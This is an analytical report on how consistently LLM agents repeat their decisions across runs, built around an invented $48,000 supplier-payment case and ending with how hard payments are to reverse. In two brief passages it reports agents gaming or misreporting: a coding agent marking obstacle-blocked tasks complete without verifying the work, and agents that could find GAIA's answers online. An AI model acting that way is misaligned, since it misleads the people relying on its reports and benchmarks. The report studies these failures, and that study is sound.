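Khatchadourian measured the correlation between decision determinism and accuracy across 21 combinations of model and task. It was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31), where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and how well decisions rested on retrieved evidence. That figure relied partly on reconstructed data, and the direct measurements did not confirm it.

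A company can't use this result to justify treating stability as a substitute for accuracy, but the result doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The interval includes moderate positive and negative correlations. Khatchadourian calculated that the study had only a 7.7% chance of detecting a correlation of the size he observed, and that it would have needed at least 611 combinations to raise that chance to 80%.

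The accuracy figures also leave out some of the instability, because Khatchadourian scored the majority decision on each case rather than each run. If HOLD is correct in the supplier case, the agent would count as fully accurate there, even though only 55 of its 100 runs ended in HOLD. A company that acts on a single run could therefore see lower accuracy than the table shows.

There are other reasons not to read the table as a ranking. Khatchadourian ran the commercial models three times per case and the local ones eight times, because of cost. Case-level determinism is easier to achieve over three runs than eight, which favours Claude and Gemini, so the local models' lead in stability may be larger than it looks. Even eight runs could easily miss a flip that happens in one run out of twenty. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not complete every case, because the study ran out of API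 credit for one and hit usage limits for the other. The Claude rows probably include ordinary sampling variation, because the requests to Anthropic's models omitted the intended temperature of zero. The cases and tools are simulated, and newer versions have since replaced the commercial models.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025), an earlier study by Khatchadourian and Franco, gives some support to the pattern of smaller models being steadier. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave completely consistent output, while GPT-OSS-120B's output was only 12.5% consistent. Each condition had only 16 runs, so the interval for the larger model is wide, from 3.5% to 36%. The tasks, such as answering questions about documents, also didn't involve the multi-step tool use of an agent. Stability varied by task as well. Database queries stayed stable even at a temperature of 0.2, while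 answers based on retrieved documents drifted.

A model's size alone doesn't determine how consistent it is. Of the four models in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions per task. Llama 3.1 70B was the least consistent, with 4.2. A company has to measure both accuracy and consistency.

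### Different steps, same decision

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same decision in every run on 72% of the compliance alerts, but made the same tool calls in every run on only 44%. On the data task, the figures were 64% and 20%. Khatchadourian found that the Claude and Gemini models generally showed this gap, often reaching the same answer after looking up different things.

GPT-OSS 20B made identical tool calls in every run on 92% of the alerts, but its decisions matched across runs on only 86%. So on at least 6% of the alerts, it made the same tool calls each time and still reached different decisions. A company that monitored only its agent's tool calls would miss these changes in decision.

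In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan examines the steps in more detail. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. All runs used a temperature of 1.0, the usual default. He then compared the runs in pairs.

He measures how similar the tool order is in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements of tool names needed to turn one sequence into the other. He divides that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one run looks up the invoice and the supplier, and another also looks up the bank-verification record, they differ by one insertion out of three steps, so their similarity is 0.67. For a payment, skipping the bank-verification lookup could by itself make a run dangerous.

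Argument similarity is the share of argument values (the inputs to the tools) that runs have in common when lined up step by step. It averaged 0.69, compared with 0.87 for tool order. The agents usually followed the same procedure but filled in the details differently.

Most of this variation in details appears to have been harmless, since the similarity of arguments had no significant relationship with correctness. An agent might search for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another and find the same person. Yagubyan also split the results at the median of tool-order similarity. In the half with more similar tool orders, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% in the other half.

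That is good evidence against treating every difference between runs as a fault. It is weaker evidence that tool order predicts failure, because part of the relationship comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if it called every tool the task required, so a run that skipped one was wrong by definition and also differed from the runs that called it. Hard tasks may also produce both more variation and more errors.

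The finding about arguments also needs careful interpretation when one argument is a bank account. Wording a search differently usually does no damage. Calling the payment tool with the old account number in one run and the new one in another would barely change an average over all arguments, but it would change who gets the $48,000. Yagubyan's scoring partly allowed for this. In one example, it checked that an email went to the right person and mentioned the right time, but did not check the rest of the wording. A company could do the same by comparing the payee, account and amount exactly, and ignoring differences in search terms.

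Vague instructions made agents less consistent. On requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call", the similarity of arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks, and the similarity of tool order was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Each category had only three or four tasks, but the computer-use study had a similar result. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Some of that improvement came from a higher success rate, because the rewritten instructions included more of what the marking software would check.

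Knowing where runs diverge may help with monitoring. In Yagubyan's data, 60% of the first differences between two runs occurred in the first two steps. In the supplier case, an early difference could be whether the agent opens the supplier's record.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running each task five times on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which they warn may overstate the consistency of agents that perform best at a higher temperature.

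The two benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and the airline part of τ-bench. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the evaluation included only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy across the board but did not reliably raise consistency. Faulty marking therefore doesn't explain all of the variation.

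Over the 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The reliability score covers more than whether an agent repeats its decisions. It averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Consistency also includes variation in the steps taken and the computing resources used. Robustness was already high for most models, so it had little room to rise, which may explain some of the slow progress.

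Outcome consistency comes closer to measuring whether an agent will repeat its decision. Agents on the leaderboard of Princeton's tracker score from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.87 means that in about 8% of pairs of runs on the same task, one run succeeded and the other failed, and a score of 0.55 means this happened in about 28% of pairs. The four most accurate agents, which succeeded 75% to 80% of the time, scored between 0.81 and 0.87. The next highest score, 0.80, belonged to the least accurate agent, which was fairly consistent because it usually failed, succeeding only 16.7% of the time.

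Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be measured separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect. They accept that an agent that was always right would also always be consistent. But two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one on a fixed set of tasks and the other at random. There is some evidence on the leaderboard that better models will solve the problem by themselves, since the most accurate agents are also the most consistent in their outcomes. But even with these agents, a company that ran a task twice would get one success and one failure about one time in ten.

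The newest models in the comparison are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University says it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Before the final runs, the researchers blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including copies of the benchmark on the web. An agent that looks up the answers would seem more accurate than it is, and probably more consistent.

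Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. This explanation fits the gap between decisions and tool calls in Khatchadourian's results, but neither study tested it directly.

In the τ-bench tests, a language model also checked the record of each run against rules on unauthorised changes, transaction amounts, identity checks and resistance to manipulation. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models broke fewer rules overall and serious violations were rare. An agent can call the right tools in the right order and still refund the wrong amount because of one bad argument. The results come from 26 tasks and an automated judge, so they are a poor estimate of how often a deployed agent would make such an error, but they are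 a reason for a company to check amounts separately from the agent's general consistency.

### Where repeated runs mostly agree

Some studies have found much less variation. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran five kinds of finance and accounting task 50 times each on identical inputs. They used three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. According to Khatchadourian's summary, binary classification was almost perfectly reproducible, while outputs for more complex tasks varied more. The statistical conclusions researchers would draw from the outputs were also robust.

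This is far more data than any of the agent studies have, and it shows that models' decisions don't always vary as much as they did in the supplier case. A company that needs a model to sort clear documents into two groups may see very few decisions change between runs.

Agents can also be consistent on more complicated tasks. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a system of agents that tests the touchscreen software in cars by looking at the screen and tapping, as a person would. In five runs of each of six test scenarios, the system never declared the same function working in one run and faulty in another, but some runs did not finish. Six scenarios are not many, but the result shows that an agent's instability can take the form of missing decisions instead of conflicting ones.

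Stable average scores are weaker evidence of stable decisions, because individual answers can change while the average stays the same. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs, all at temperature zero, of a system that answers questions about long conversations. Accuracy varied by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. In *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of quantitative finance tasks, the scores for question answering and reasoning had a standard deviation below half a percentage point over three runs, even at temperature 0.7.

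Two runs can have similar average accuracy even if they make errors on different cases. Two of the *MemCode* runs had 1,200 and 1,199 correct answers. They might have differed in whether they were right on just one question, or in principle on as many as 681. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being right on each of 1,000 cases. Its overall accuracy will usually stay within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%, but any two runs will differ in whether they are right on about 32% of cases. These differences are tolerable for a researcher comparing models, but not for a supplier waiting for one invoice to be paid.

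Kim shows that in financial economics research, measures based on a single run of a language model can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. Wang and Wang's more favourable result may therefore depend on the task and the statistical method. Khatchadourian accepts their finding for research but argues that a regulator examining one transaction needs that particular decision to be reproducible.

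A yes-or-no question also makes agreement between runs more likely. In the supplier case, recording only whether the agent paid nearly doubles that agreement but doesn't change how often the agent pays.

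## When one category must answer several questions

In the supplier case, 55 of the 100 runs ended in HOLD. Some may have held the invoice because nobody had verified the new account, and others because the model wrongly concluded that the supplier's bill was in dispute. The program receives the same word either way, so its records show 55 runs in agreement.

### Eighty-one profiles and four words

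An axis must be a question that has a fixed list of possible answers and is separate from the other questions. "Should the company pay?" is not an axis, because its answer depends on the answers to all the others.

Three of the four questions in the supplier case can already be answered yes, no or unknown. The other, how much delay would cost, can be answered the same way if the company sets a threshold, such as "Would delay cost more than $1,000?" A profile is a set of answers, one to each question. With three possible answers to each of four questions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 profiles. The supplier case has this profile: debt yes, account unknown, authority yes, costly delay no.

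The category is then a function of the profile:

decision = f(debt, account, authority, delay)

Suppose the company wants to pay only when it owes the debt, the account belongs to the supplier and the amount is within the agent's authority, regardless of what delay would cost. PAY then covers three profiles. HOLD, REJECT and ESCALATE must share the other 78, so at least one of them covers 26 or more. Someone who sees only the word can't tell which profile produced it.

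Any payment system must eventually reduce a case to one action, because the money either moves or stays. If the model does this while choosing a single word, f, the rule that combines the answers into an action, isn't written down and can change from run to run. Having the model report the four answers separately and combining them in ordinary code keeps f fixed and leaves a record of the answers.

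The lost answers matter when somebody has to act on a HOLD. If the account is unverified, a clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company had before the email arrived. If the invoice is in dispute, the clerk should ask the department that ordered the goods whether they came. A clerk who sees only HOLD might assume there is a dispute, confirm that the goods arrived and release the payment. Those steps are sensible for a dispute, but if the problem is an unverified account, they would send $48,000 to it.

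*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes a method for specifying what companies' agents may do, separates three outcomes that a single category such as HOLD can combine. An agent abstains when evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, escalates when an accountable person should decide, and asks for clarification when the request is ambiguous. If one category covers all three, a reader can't tell whether the problem lay in the evidence, the risk or the request. This separation is a design rule rather than an experimental finding, but the clerk's mistake shows why a company might want it.

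### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

A single category also forces the model to weigh the axes against one another. In the supplier case, waiting costs $480 and a payment to a thief costs $48,000. On those figures alone, paying has the lower expected cost only if the chance of theft is below about 1%. The company has given the agent neither an estimate of that chance nor a rule for comparing the two costs, so the model has to come up with both in each run. Even with every fact right, it may treat theft as remote in one run and pay to avoid the fee, then treat theft as a serious possibility in the next and hold the payment.

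*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) gives some evidence that priorities of this kind affect individual verdicts. It examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. Rerunning the judge on the same prompts and answers moved the overall score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Criteria that put accuracy first raised that share by another 6.7 percentage points, again with little effect on the overall score.

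Asking the judge for only a label had a much larger effect. The share of outcomes that changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than with a plain rerun, and the overall score fell by 4.09 points. Leaving out the written trade-off can therefore change the judgement as well as shorten it. These comparisons are between different instructions, so they don't show that writing down a trade-off would make repeated runs agree more often.

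### How an unknown disappears

Some developers ask the model for a confidence score as well as a category. The score may not help if nearly all the uncertainty is about one question. Suppose the model is 99% likely to be right that the company owes the debt, 99% likely to be right that the payment is authorized, and only 50% likely to be right that the account is the supplier's. If these are independent, the chance that all three conditions hold is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.50, or 49%. A confidence score that behaved like an average of the three would be 83%, which might look high enough to justify paying.

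A total score can hide disagreement about its parts. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marked students' answers to online reasoning tasks. On the economics tasks, they disagreed about most of the individual criteria but agreed more closely on the total, partly because differences on one criterion offset differences on another. Such offsetting is tolerable in an exam, where a clear argument can make up for thin evidence, but not in a payment decision, where even a genuine debt doesn't justify sending money to a stranger's bank account.

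An agent can also overlook an unknown before the model weighs the evidence, by treating a failed search as a finding. If the service that verifies bank accounts times out, the agent has learned nothing about the account, but the model could easily conclude "no problem found". *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires software to label each piece of required evidence as found, searched for without a match, missing because the lookup failed, or out of date. If a required item isn't resolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name the item. Whether an empty search shows that no match exists depends on how complete the source is. An empty result from a full register of the supplier's accounts is much stronger evidence than one from a list last updated in 2019.

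*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a benchmark that measured what can happen without such a rule. It used 23,000 software-generated credit cases across seven Latin American jurisdictions. Each case needed evidence from several providers, any of which might fail to respond. In 3,582 cases, at least one source needed for the compliance conclusion had not answered, so the correct outcome was to escalate. A pipeline that ignored missing replies decided 55.1% of these cases anyway, compared with 6.5% when a layer checked and repaired its work. Akhtyamov calls a decision made without the necessary replies a silent decision.

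The experiment was a simulation that used no language model. Akhtyamov also assumed the performance of the checking layer, which detected each error with probability 0.85 and corrected each detected error with probability 0.92. Together, those rates remove 78% of errors, and the pipeline's false alarms fell by the same 78%, from 22.5% to 5.0%. Silent decisions fell by 88%. The improvement therefore mostly reflects the rates Akhtyamov chose. The paper acknowledges this by treating the run as evidence of where failures concentrate, not of how well a real checker would repair them. The 55.1% figure illustrates how many decisions can rest on missing evidence when nothing in a pipeline looks for the gaps, but it is not an estimate of how often a language-model agent would decide without evidence.

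*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports evidence of similar behaviour in a real model. It tested coding agents on tasks with obstacles and gave them a tool for handing the problem to a person. When the obstacle persisted, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs. It tended instead to mark the task complete without verifying the work, often when its record already contained all the evidence of the obstacle. This result covers one model on programming tasks, but a company shouldn't assume that an agent will choose ESCALATE just because it is on the list.

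### Collapse into the fallback label

Developers often tell a model which category to choose when a case is unclear. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) found that models can overuse such categories and underuse the others. They had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hate speech and sarcasm. The instructions were to answer "Other" for an unclear topic, "Neutral" for unclear sentiment, and "No" if the model couldn't tell whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. Each model labelled a quarter of the comments, and all four labelled a shared sample of 20%.

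"No" accounted for 95.4% of the hate-speech labels and 96.4% of the sarcasm labels. Human annotators also labelled 500 of the comments and found 46 hateful and 35 sarcastic. On average, the models missed 79.9% of the hateful comments and 75% of the sarcastic ones. In the shared sample, the four models often agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but they never all agreed that one was. After correcting for chance, their agreement on sarcasm was about zero.

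Claude behaved differently from the other three. It labelled 33 of the 500 comments sarcastic, close to the human total, while Gemini labelled only two. But Claude also labelled 231 comments negative, compared with the annotators' 90, so avoiding the fallback label did not make it accurate.

The human annotators were also told to answer "No" when unsure, yet they found far more hate speech and sarcasm, so that instruction can't fully explain the models' lower counts. The models may have had trouble with Bengali sarcasm. Still, under those instructions "No" could mean either "this is not sarcastic" or "I can't tell", and nobody could separate the two afterwards.

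The study also suggests that splitting up the decision may not fix the problem. The models already labeled each of the four dimensions separately, but separate questions preserve an unknown only if "unknown" is a permitted answer. In a payment system, a fallback of HOLD would at least keep the money in the company's account, but the HOLD label would still not show which invoices had an unverified account.

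### Harmless flips and costly ones

Some flips occur because two labels fit the same situation. In the supplier case, the company should keep its money for now, which calls for HOLD, and somebody should check the account, which calls for ESCALATE. An agent could reach the same conclusion in every run and still switch between the two labels.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in human ratings. It distinguishes forced choice, where a rater must select one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable option. If a comment is toxic on one fair reading and harmless on another, forced choice records only the option the rater happened to select. In an experiment where five commercial models rated comments for toxicity, the model that looked best under the usual validation method performed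 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for ambiguity.

A payments team that marks an agent's answers against one "correct" word runs the same risk, because it would count ESCALATE as an error whenever the marker had written HOLD. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that a rating task can avoid the ambiguity with an extra option, such as "maybe", and a clear instruction about when to use it. The company could instead define its two words so that they don't overlap. HOLD might mean somebody has already requested the missing evidence, while ESCALATE could mean a person needs to act.

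Letting the model return several labels at once is a less reliable fix. In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters texts that could carry several labels, such as tweets expressing more than one emotion. They recorded the probability of every label each time a model generated one. The larger and further-trained models usually chose labels one at a time, putting nearly all the probability on a single label at each step, so the probabilities gave little indication of which labels would follow.

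On the tweets, 48.1% to 69.2% of the time, depending on the model, the next label generated was not the one with the second-highest probability at the first step. A company that saw HOLD at 97% and ESCALATE at 2% could not safely conclude that ESCALATE was the agent's second choice. The models also tended to give several labels more often when more of the examples in the prompt did, so the number of labels may reflect the prompt as much as the case. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

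A cost table shows which flips matter, whatever the labels are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that HOLD costs the $480 late fee, ESCALATE costs $520 (the late fee plus $40 of staff time), and REJECT costs $780 (the late fee plus $300 the company spends to reinstate the invoice). PAY costs $48,000 if the account belongs to a thief and nothing if it belongs to the supplier.

| Decisions in the two runs | Share of all pairs of runs | Difference in cost if the account is a thief's | Difference in cost if it is the supplier's |
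|---|---|---|---|
| PAY and HOLD | 16.5% | $47,520 | $480 |
| PAY and ESCALATE | 7.5% | $47,480 | $520 |
| PAY and REJECT | 1.5% | $47,220 | $780 |
| HOLD and ESCALATE | 27.5% | $40 | $40 |
| HOLD and REJECT | 5.5% | $300 | $300 |
| REJECT and ESCALATE | 2.5% | $260 | $260 |

The most common flip, between HOLD and ESCALATE, also changes the cost least. Flips that don't involve PAY make up 58% of all flips, but if the account belongs to a thief, they contribute only 0.3% of the average difference in cost between two runs.

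The $40 figure depends on somebody reading the held invoices. If nobody does, a flip from ESCALATE to HOLD could leave a supplier unpaid for months.

The cost of a flip between PAY and HOLD depends almost entirely on who owns the account, and is 99 times higher if the owner is a thief. In the supplier case, the owner's identity is the one fact the company doesn't know, and neither PAY nor HOLD shows that it is missing.

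### Adding an option can change the choice

The list of categories is part of the model's input, so changing the list may change the decision. Such a change is not strictly a flip, because the two inputs differ. But a company that adds a fifth category may reasonably expect the agent to keep choosing between PAY and HOLD as before.

That expectation is a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this principle, adding an option that is neither the right answer nor its strongest rival leaves the odds between those two unchanged. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested the principle in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), using 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option and generates no text. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before publishing any results, which makes it harder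 to pick out a favourable finding afterwards.

In one task, Jev sorted bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. The researchers offered it the right answer and the strongest wrong one, then added a third option. An unrelated or merely similar option changed Jev's top choice on 5% to 6% of the messages, and a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed it on 15%. Repeating the same call changed it on about 1%. Some added options shifted the odds between the other two even though they received at most 0.1% of the probability. Average accuracy hardly changed, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed these effects.

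*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that the principle failed for two more decision models. These models differ from the language models inside most agents, which generate their answers as text.

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, reports an older and less formal test. It gave GPT-4o-mini 50 invented cases from five kinds of office work, including procurement and job screening. Each case came with five system prompts and 15 lists of two or three actions. With each prompt, the model chose once from each list, at a temperature of zero. The software then checked whether a single ranking of the actions could explain all the choices for each combination of case and prompt. A single ranking could explain them for 92% of the combinations in handling technical alerts, 84% in procurement and 74% in job screening.

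In one job-screening case, the model could put an applicant on hold or arrange a phone interview, and it chose the interview. When automatic rejection was added as a third option, it put the applicant on hold instead. PrefGraph attributes this to a compromise effect, in which an extreme option makes the middle one more attractive. The paper reports 15 such reversals in job screening and eight in procurement.

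A reversal between two single answers could be ordinary run-to-run variation, which temperature zero doesn't eliminate. PrefGraph also asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and got mixed answers on only 8% to 12% of the lists, so this variation probably doesn't explain most of the reversals. GPT-4o-mini, which is several generations old, both generated and answered the cases, and there was no human comparison. The result still justifies repeating the 100 runs, which costs little, when a company changes its list of categories, because the old decision distribution may no longer apply.

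### Whether separate answers are more stable

The most useful experiment would run one agent many times on the same cases, asking for a single category in half the runs and an answer on each axis in the other half, and compare how often the decisions changed. No published study appears to have done this. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* recommends a related comparison for future work, between overall scores that a model generates directly and those that software calculates from the separate criteria. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares how well overall scores and separate trait scores match human scores, but not whether they repeat.

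The closest result comes from Jev. Rajput and colleagues replaced the single choice with a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The scores then barely depended on which other options were listed, and they varied much less between identical calls. But picking the option with the highest "yes" score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the single choice. The test is only a partial guide to payments, because answering "Is HOLD the right label?" still requires the model to weigh everything at once, whereas a question like "Has anyone verified this account?" concerns a single fact.

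Jev also answered questions independently when they shared a call. Adding between one and 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions changed the average probability of an answer by less than 0.001. A company using a language model can't assume the same independence, because the model generates its second answer from text that already contains the first.

Research on models as graders supports asking separate questions, though it measures agreement between different models rather than between repeated runs of one. *CheckEval* (Lee et al., 2025) split broad rating criteria into yes-or-no questions, and average agreement among 12 models rose by 0.45. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replacing free-form scores with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between model graders from 0.35 to 0.82. However, if several models share a misreading, a checklist would help them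 agree on the wrong answer.

The wording of the questions may matter as much as their number. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put 44 questions about one research paper to a DeepSeek model eight times. The similarity between repeated answers averaged 0.921 for factual questions, such as those about publication details, and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. The measure compares text, so some of the difference comes from the model wording the same answer differently. Even so, the result suggests asking whether the new account number matches the one on file rather than whether the change of account seems legitimate.

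### Four answers and four chances to err

The strongest objection to separate answers is that each one is another opportunity for a mistake. Suppose an agent answers every axis correctly 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and an error on any axis is enough to stop a sound payment. The probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078

So the company would wrongly delay up to 7.8% of its sound payments. If its rule ignored the cost of delay, only three answers would matter and the maximum would be 5.9%.

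The agent can pay an unverified account only if it wrongly reports that somebody has verified the account, which it does at most 2% of the time. In the invented single-category case, the agent paid 15% of the time. The extra questions add delays but no new ways to pay a thief, because a correct answer about the account blocks the payment whatever the other answers are.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, but it matters little here. Human graders are prone to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the score for each separate quality. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports a possible case in language testing, where a rater's overall score correlated better with the reference scores for separate qualities than the rater's own scores for those qualities did. For logicality, the correlation was 0.762 for the overall score and 0.723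 for the rater's logicality score. An agent might similarly be more willing to accept a new account when the rest of an invoice looks right. But the share of delayed payments would rise only to 8% if errors never coincided, and would fall to 2% if they always did. The limit on payments to unverified accounts would stay at 2% in either case.

The 98% is a much weaker assumption. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), the reliability of model graders on one dataset ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity but from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence, and no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion tested. These statistical coefficients can't replace the 98% in the calculation, but they are a reason to measure each axis separately.

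Average accuracy on the account axis could also mislead. If 20 of 1,000 invoices have an unverified account, an agent that always reports the account as verified is right 98% of the time but approves the account on all 20. The company needs the error rate on unverified accounts. In the supplier case, separate answers beat the single category only if that rate is below 15%.

Asking a second model the same question may catch fewer of these errors than a company hopes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three language models on grading tasks. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

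Badly chosen questions can also create errors. *Judge Anything* (2025) found that checklists generally improved how models scored single answers but could worsen their comparisons of two answers. In one example, a checklist for judging a picture of a gun led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat the gun as harmful content, although the picture was acceptable. Similarly, including the question "Has anything about this supplier changed?" in a payments checklist might lead an agent to stop invoices because the supplier has a new logo.

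Even if every axis meets the 98% standard, separate answers can cost more in delayed payments than they save in prevented thefts. The assumptions least favourable to them are that the single-category agent never delays a sound payment and that each wrongful delay costs the full $480. Under those assumptions, separate answers cost up to $37 for each sound invoice. They save about $6,180 for each fraudulent one, because they cut the chance of payment from 15% to 2%. They therefore save more than they cost if there is more than one fraudulent invoice for every 165 sound ones. Few companies see fraud that often across all their invoices. The rate may well be higher among invoices that arrive with a change of bank account, and a company could ask the separate questions only for those.

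## Irreversible payments and the case against acting on one category from one run

If the agent wrongly holds the supplier's invoice, the company can pay it later, and the mistake costs $480. If the agent wrongly pays it, the cost depends on whether the company can recover its $48,000, which depends largely on the payment system used.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with certainty at acceptable cost. By that definition almost every payment is irreversible to some degree. A company therefore needs to know how long it has to ask for the money back, how much asking costs and how likely the request is to succeed. Even if the company asks well before the deadline, it may not recover the money if the recipient has already emptied the account.

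| How the company pays | How it can try to get the money back | Time allowed | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Dispute the charge through its own bank | Usually weeks or months | The seller can contest the dispute |
| Bank debit (the supplier collects the money) | Ask its own bank to return the debit | Often only days for a business | Its own bank, if the claim is late or outside the rules |
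| Fedwire transfer | Ask the recipient's bank | No right to cancel after settlement | The recipient's bank |
| FedNow transfer | Send a return request | 60 days, except for reports of fraud | The recipient's bank |
| SEPA Instant transfer | Send a recall | A limited number of days, one attempt | The recipient's bank |
| Public blockchain transfer | Ask the recipient | No procedure exists | The recipient |

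Card and debit rules protect payers the most, though the limits vary by scheme and country. They don't help a company whose agent refunds the wrong customer, because a cardholder's right to dispute a charge doesn't let the company take back a refund. They also help little against a thief who sends new bank details, because the thief is asking for a bank transfer rather than a card or debit payment.

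Fedwire is the US central bank's system for large transfers. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025) describes settlement on it as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". The average Fedwire payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was about $18,000, so a payment for a $48,000 invoice wouldn't look unusual.

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, runs at all hours, and recipients can use the money immediately. It could easily be used to pay this invoice. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) announced that the limit per payment would rise from $1 million to $10 million in November 2025.

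The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) describes how a payment can be returned. The payer's bank sends a return request, normally within 60 days of settlement, though that limit doesn't apply to reports of fraud. The recipient's bank can agree, send back part of the money, refuse, or reply that it is investigating. The procedures strongly recommend an answer by midnight on the next business day, and a final answer within ten business days if the bank has to investigate.

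Those deadlines are in business days, but the payments go through every day of the week. If an agent pays a thief at 8 p.m. on a Friday and the company notices within a minute, the recipient's bank can still take until the end of Monday to reply, which gives the thief the whole weekend to move the money.

A FedNow payment can still fail at one point after it has settled. The recipient's bank may accept a payment "without posting", meaning it has the money but hasn't yet credited its customer. The bank then investigates, and must return the funds if it rejects the payment. This could help a company that has paid a thief, but only if the recipient's bank is suspicious, and the company can't ask for the delay in advance.

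US law gives a business little extra protection here. The eCFR's *§ 210.40 Authority, purpose, and scope* incorporates Article 4A, a body of commercial law on funds transfers, into the federal rules for FedNow transfers. According to the official commentary, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a consumer-protection law, may also cover transfers to or from consumers, and it prevails if the two conflict. Payments between companies don't get that protection.

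In Europe, SEPA Instant moves euros between accounts in under ten seconds at any hour. Payment Expert's *SEPA Instant payments* (2026) reports that the EU has made it mandatory for most banks in the euro area. An ordinary transfer used to leave about 24 hours to block a fraudulent payment, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Security and accounts*. Instant transfers remove the gap between the customer's instruction and the sending of the money, during which banks examined suspicious cases, as the Italian bank UniCredit explains in the same source.

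A bank can still ask for an instant payment back but, as with FedNow, this is only a request. Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a manual for banking software, lists the grounds as duplicate payment, technical problems and fraud. The European Payments Council's *SCT Inst Inter-PSP Implementation Guidelines* (2025) also refer to a "request for recall by the originator", meaning the payer. According to *EPC 2025 SEPA Rulebook Updates*, a summary by the software company Mambu, the 2025 rules allow one recall per transaction, so a company can't ask again after a refusal.

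An agent's poor judgement is not among Oracle's three grounds. A payment to a thief would probably count as fraud. If the agent paid a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, the company would have to settle the matter with the supplier.

On a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, no bank or operator can reverse a confirmed transfer. Some companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but freezing a thief's tokens doesn't by itself return them to the victim.

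### From one run to a lost payment

The case against letting the word PAY release the money rests on four claims:

1. On some cases, the agent's decision distribution is spread over several decisions.
2. One category from one run does not show how spread out it is.
3. The program carries out whichever decision it receives.
4. A wrong payment costs far more than a delay, and the company can't reliably undo it.

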